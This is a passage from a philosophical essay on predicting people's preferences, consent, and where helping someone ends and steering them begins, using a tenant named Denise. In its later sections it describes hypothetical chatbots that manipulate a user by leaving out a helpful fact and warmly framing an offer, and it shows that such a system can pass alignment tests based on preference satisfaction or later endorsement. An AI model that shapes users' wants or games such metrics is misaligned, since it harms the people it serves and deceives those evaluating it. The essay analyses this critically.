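A defender of the machine could reply that all this gives too much weight to procedure. On a preference-satisfaction view, people should get what they prefer, and asking is one way to find out what that is. Asking takes time, can upset people, and sometimes leads them to choose worse, as it seems to have done for the students who explained their taste in posters. Its benefit is roughly the chance that the prediction is wrong multiplied by the harm a wrong prediction would do. If the machine is never wrong, that benefit is zero and only the drawbacks remain, so on this view the prediction has spared Denise a difficult interview and several days of worry.

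This reply is strong when a taste is settled and the stakes are low. A man who has taken an aisle seat on every flight for 20 years gains nothing from being asked. The reply is also strong when asking would defeat the purpose, as with a surprise party, or would hurt, as when an undertaker asks a new widow to choose among 12 coffin linings. It is strong for patients who can't answer, too, so a perfect version of the patient predictors would be welcome.

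The view can also account for part of Moran's and Taylor's arguments, because many people want to have a say and to understand their own reasons. If Denise is one of them, the machine will predict that too, and the office should talk to her because she would want it to. If she would prefer to skip the conversation, it is hard to see why a philosopher should insist on it.

Prediction works less well as a substitute for consent. Even if the machine correctly predicts that Denise wouldn't mind someone else signing for her, she hasn't authorised anyone to do so.

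The reply also depends on the machine leaving Denise's preferences alone. Kanwal and Tran argue that if alignment means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that gets people's compliance by shaping what they want counts as aligned just as much as one that respects them. Suppose the landlord offers only two weeks. A system that can talk to Denise could satisfy her by winning a better offer or by persuading her to want two weeks, which may be easier. The imaginary machine only reports, so it never changes what she wants, but a real assistant would often both predict and talk.

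### Interviewers change people too

Human interviewers also shape what people want, as Simon and his colleague did with Mrs. Jones. Even a questionnaire depends on interpretation. Taylor describes critics who point out that researchers must decide which values people might hold before writing statements for respondents to accept or reject, and that others can dispute those decisions.

So we can't defend asking by saying that it leaves an original preference untouched. The silent machine is better in this respect because it doesn't push anyone, but it also leaves other influences in place. Denise may want a trial partly because a friend told her that a tenant with a leaking ceiling can't lose, and she will go on believing it if nobody talks to her.

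What separates help from steering therefore can't be whether the influence comes from a person or a machine, or whether there is any influence at all. Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on how an AI system may change someone:

- **Coherence:** it should not set the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values too much against one another.
- **Endorsement:** looking back, the person should not reject what happened.
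- **Bounded influence:** preferences should not move too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Accurate beliefs:** factual errors that affect the person's preferences should not grow.
- **Open options:** the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should preserve the person's room to choose.

They express most of these mathematically but leave the measurements and thresholds open. Bounded influence, for example, depends heavily on both. The system's influence at any time is the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under some baseline. One limit applies to each distance and another to the sum of the distances.

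Denise's wish to leave the flat can be scored from 0 to 10 in each of four weekly talks. With an ordinary lawyer, she would score 5 every week. With a chatbot, she scores 6, 7, 8 and 9. If the lawyer is the baseline, the chatbot's distances from it are 1, 2, 3 and 4. They add up to 10, so the chatbot breaks a total limit of 8. If the baseline is instead no advice, she stays at 1. An honest lawyer who brings her to 5 is then 4 points away every week, which adds up to 16, so the lawyer breaks the limit too.

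Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on context, and that in education it might be a human tutor. They also admit that comparing with no intervention is not enough when a person's existing preferences come from something like addiction or discrimination.

A stricter rule, which they attribute to Carroll and colleagues, allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference considered. The Denise who wants her day in court would object to any conversation that might talk her out of it, so the lawyer would have to keep quiet. Kanwal and Tran reasonably object that this rule would often recommend doing nothing.

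### When the manipulated person is grateful

Later endorsement is attractive because it makes Denise the judge. But Kanwal and Tran measure it from the person's final preferences, which the system may have produced.

Suppose the honest lawyer gets Denise her eight weeks, and a month later her regret about not going to trial is 3 out of 10. Suppose instead that a chatbot never mentions that the leak could help her and speaks warmly of the landlord's two-week offer. She takes it, feels relieved, and a month later her regret is 1. If the highest regret allowed is 2, the chatbot passes and the lawyer fails. The endorsement test can therefore favour whoever manipulates more thoroughly if it is used alone.

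People can also come to endorse preferences that their circumstances pushed them into. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want in areas such as work, care and obedience. A woman who has always deferred to her husband about money may sincerely say she prefers it that way.

The other limits rule out some of this. If the chatbot had said that tenants never win, it would have broken the rule about accurate beliefs. But that rule requires only that errors don't grow, and Denise already believed that she had nothing to bargain with. A chatbot that doesn't mention the leak leaves her no more mistaken than before. To prohibit that omission, the rule would have to require the chatbot to volunteer facts that could change her mind.

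In a better endorsement test, Denise would first learn what the chatbot left out and how it presented the offer, and then say whether she still wants the agreement. This follows from Moran's example of the woman who felt betrayed. If Denise's preference is her own in his sense, learning about the leak should be able to affect it. If she hears everything and still prefers to leave in two weeks, perhaps because her sister has a room free, her endorsement means much more.

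Disclosure is not a complete safeguard, since the writers with the slanted autocomplete kept their new views even when researchers told them about the bias straight afterwards. Another check is whether Denise would have been just as content if the chatbot had steered her towards a trial. Researchers can't test both on one person, but they could compare groups of clients steered in opposite directions. If both groups were equally content, that would be poor evidence that either outcome suited them. Equal contentment wouldn't prove manipulation, because people also adapt happily to decisions that could have gone either way.

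MacKay says that an observer who keeps a prediction secret takes away your opportunity to defy it, though not your power to. An office that secretly acts on a prediction does the same to Denise. To have a real chance to refuse, she needs to know before the office acts that there is a prediction, and that she will still get a lawyer if she rejects it. Even then, she can't refuse influence she doesn't notice.

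Permission given in advance helps with that. A heavy drinker who goes to a counsellor knows the counsellor hopes he will drink less, and he can leave. The counsellor is trying to change what he wants, but the drinker agreed to this before the counselling had affected his preferences. A shopping assistant that uses the same techniques to sell him a more expensive phone has no such permission.

But people can't always judge a change before they've been through it. A woman who takes up the violin at 40 can agree to lessons, but she doesn't yet have the ear for music that the lessons may give her. Her teacher can ask at the start what she hopes for and ask again after a few months, and she can stop whenever she likes.
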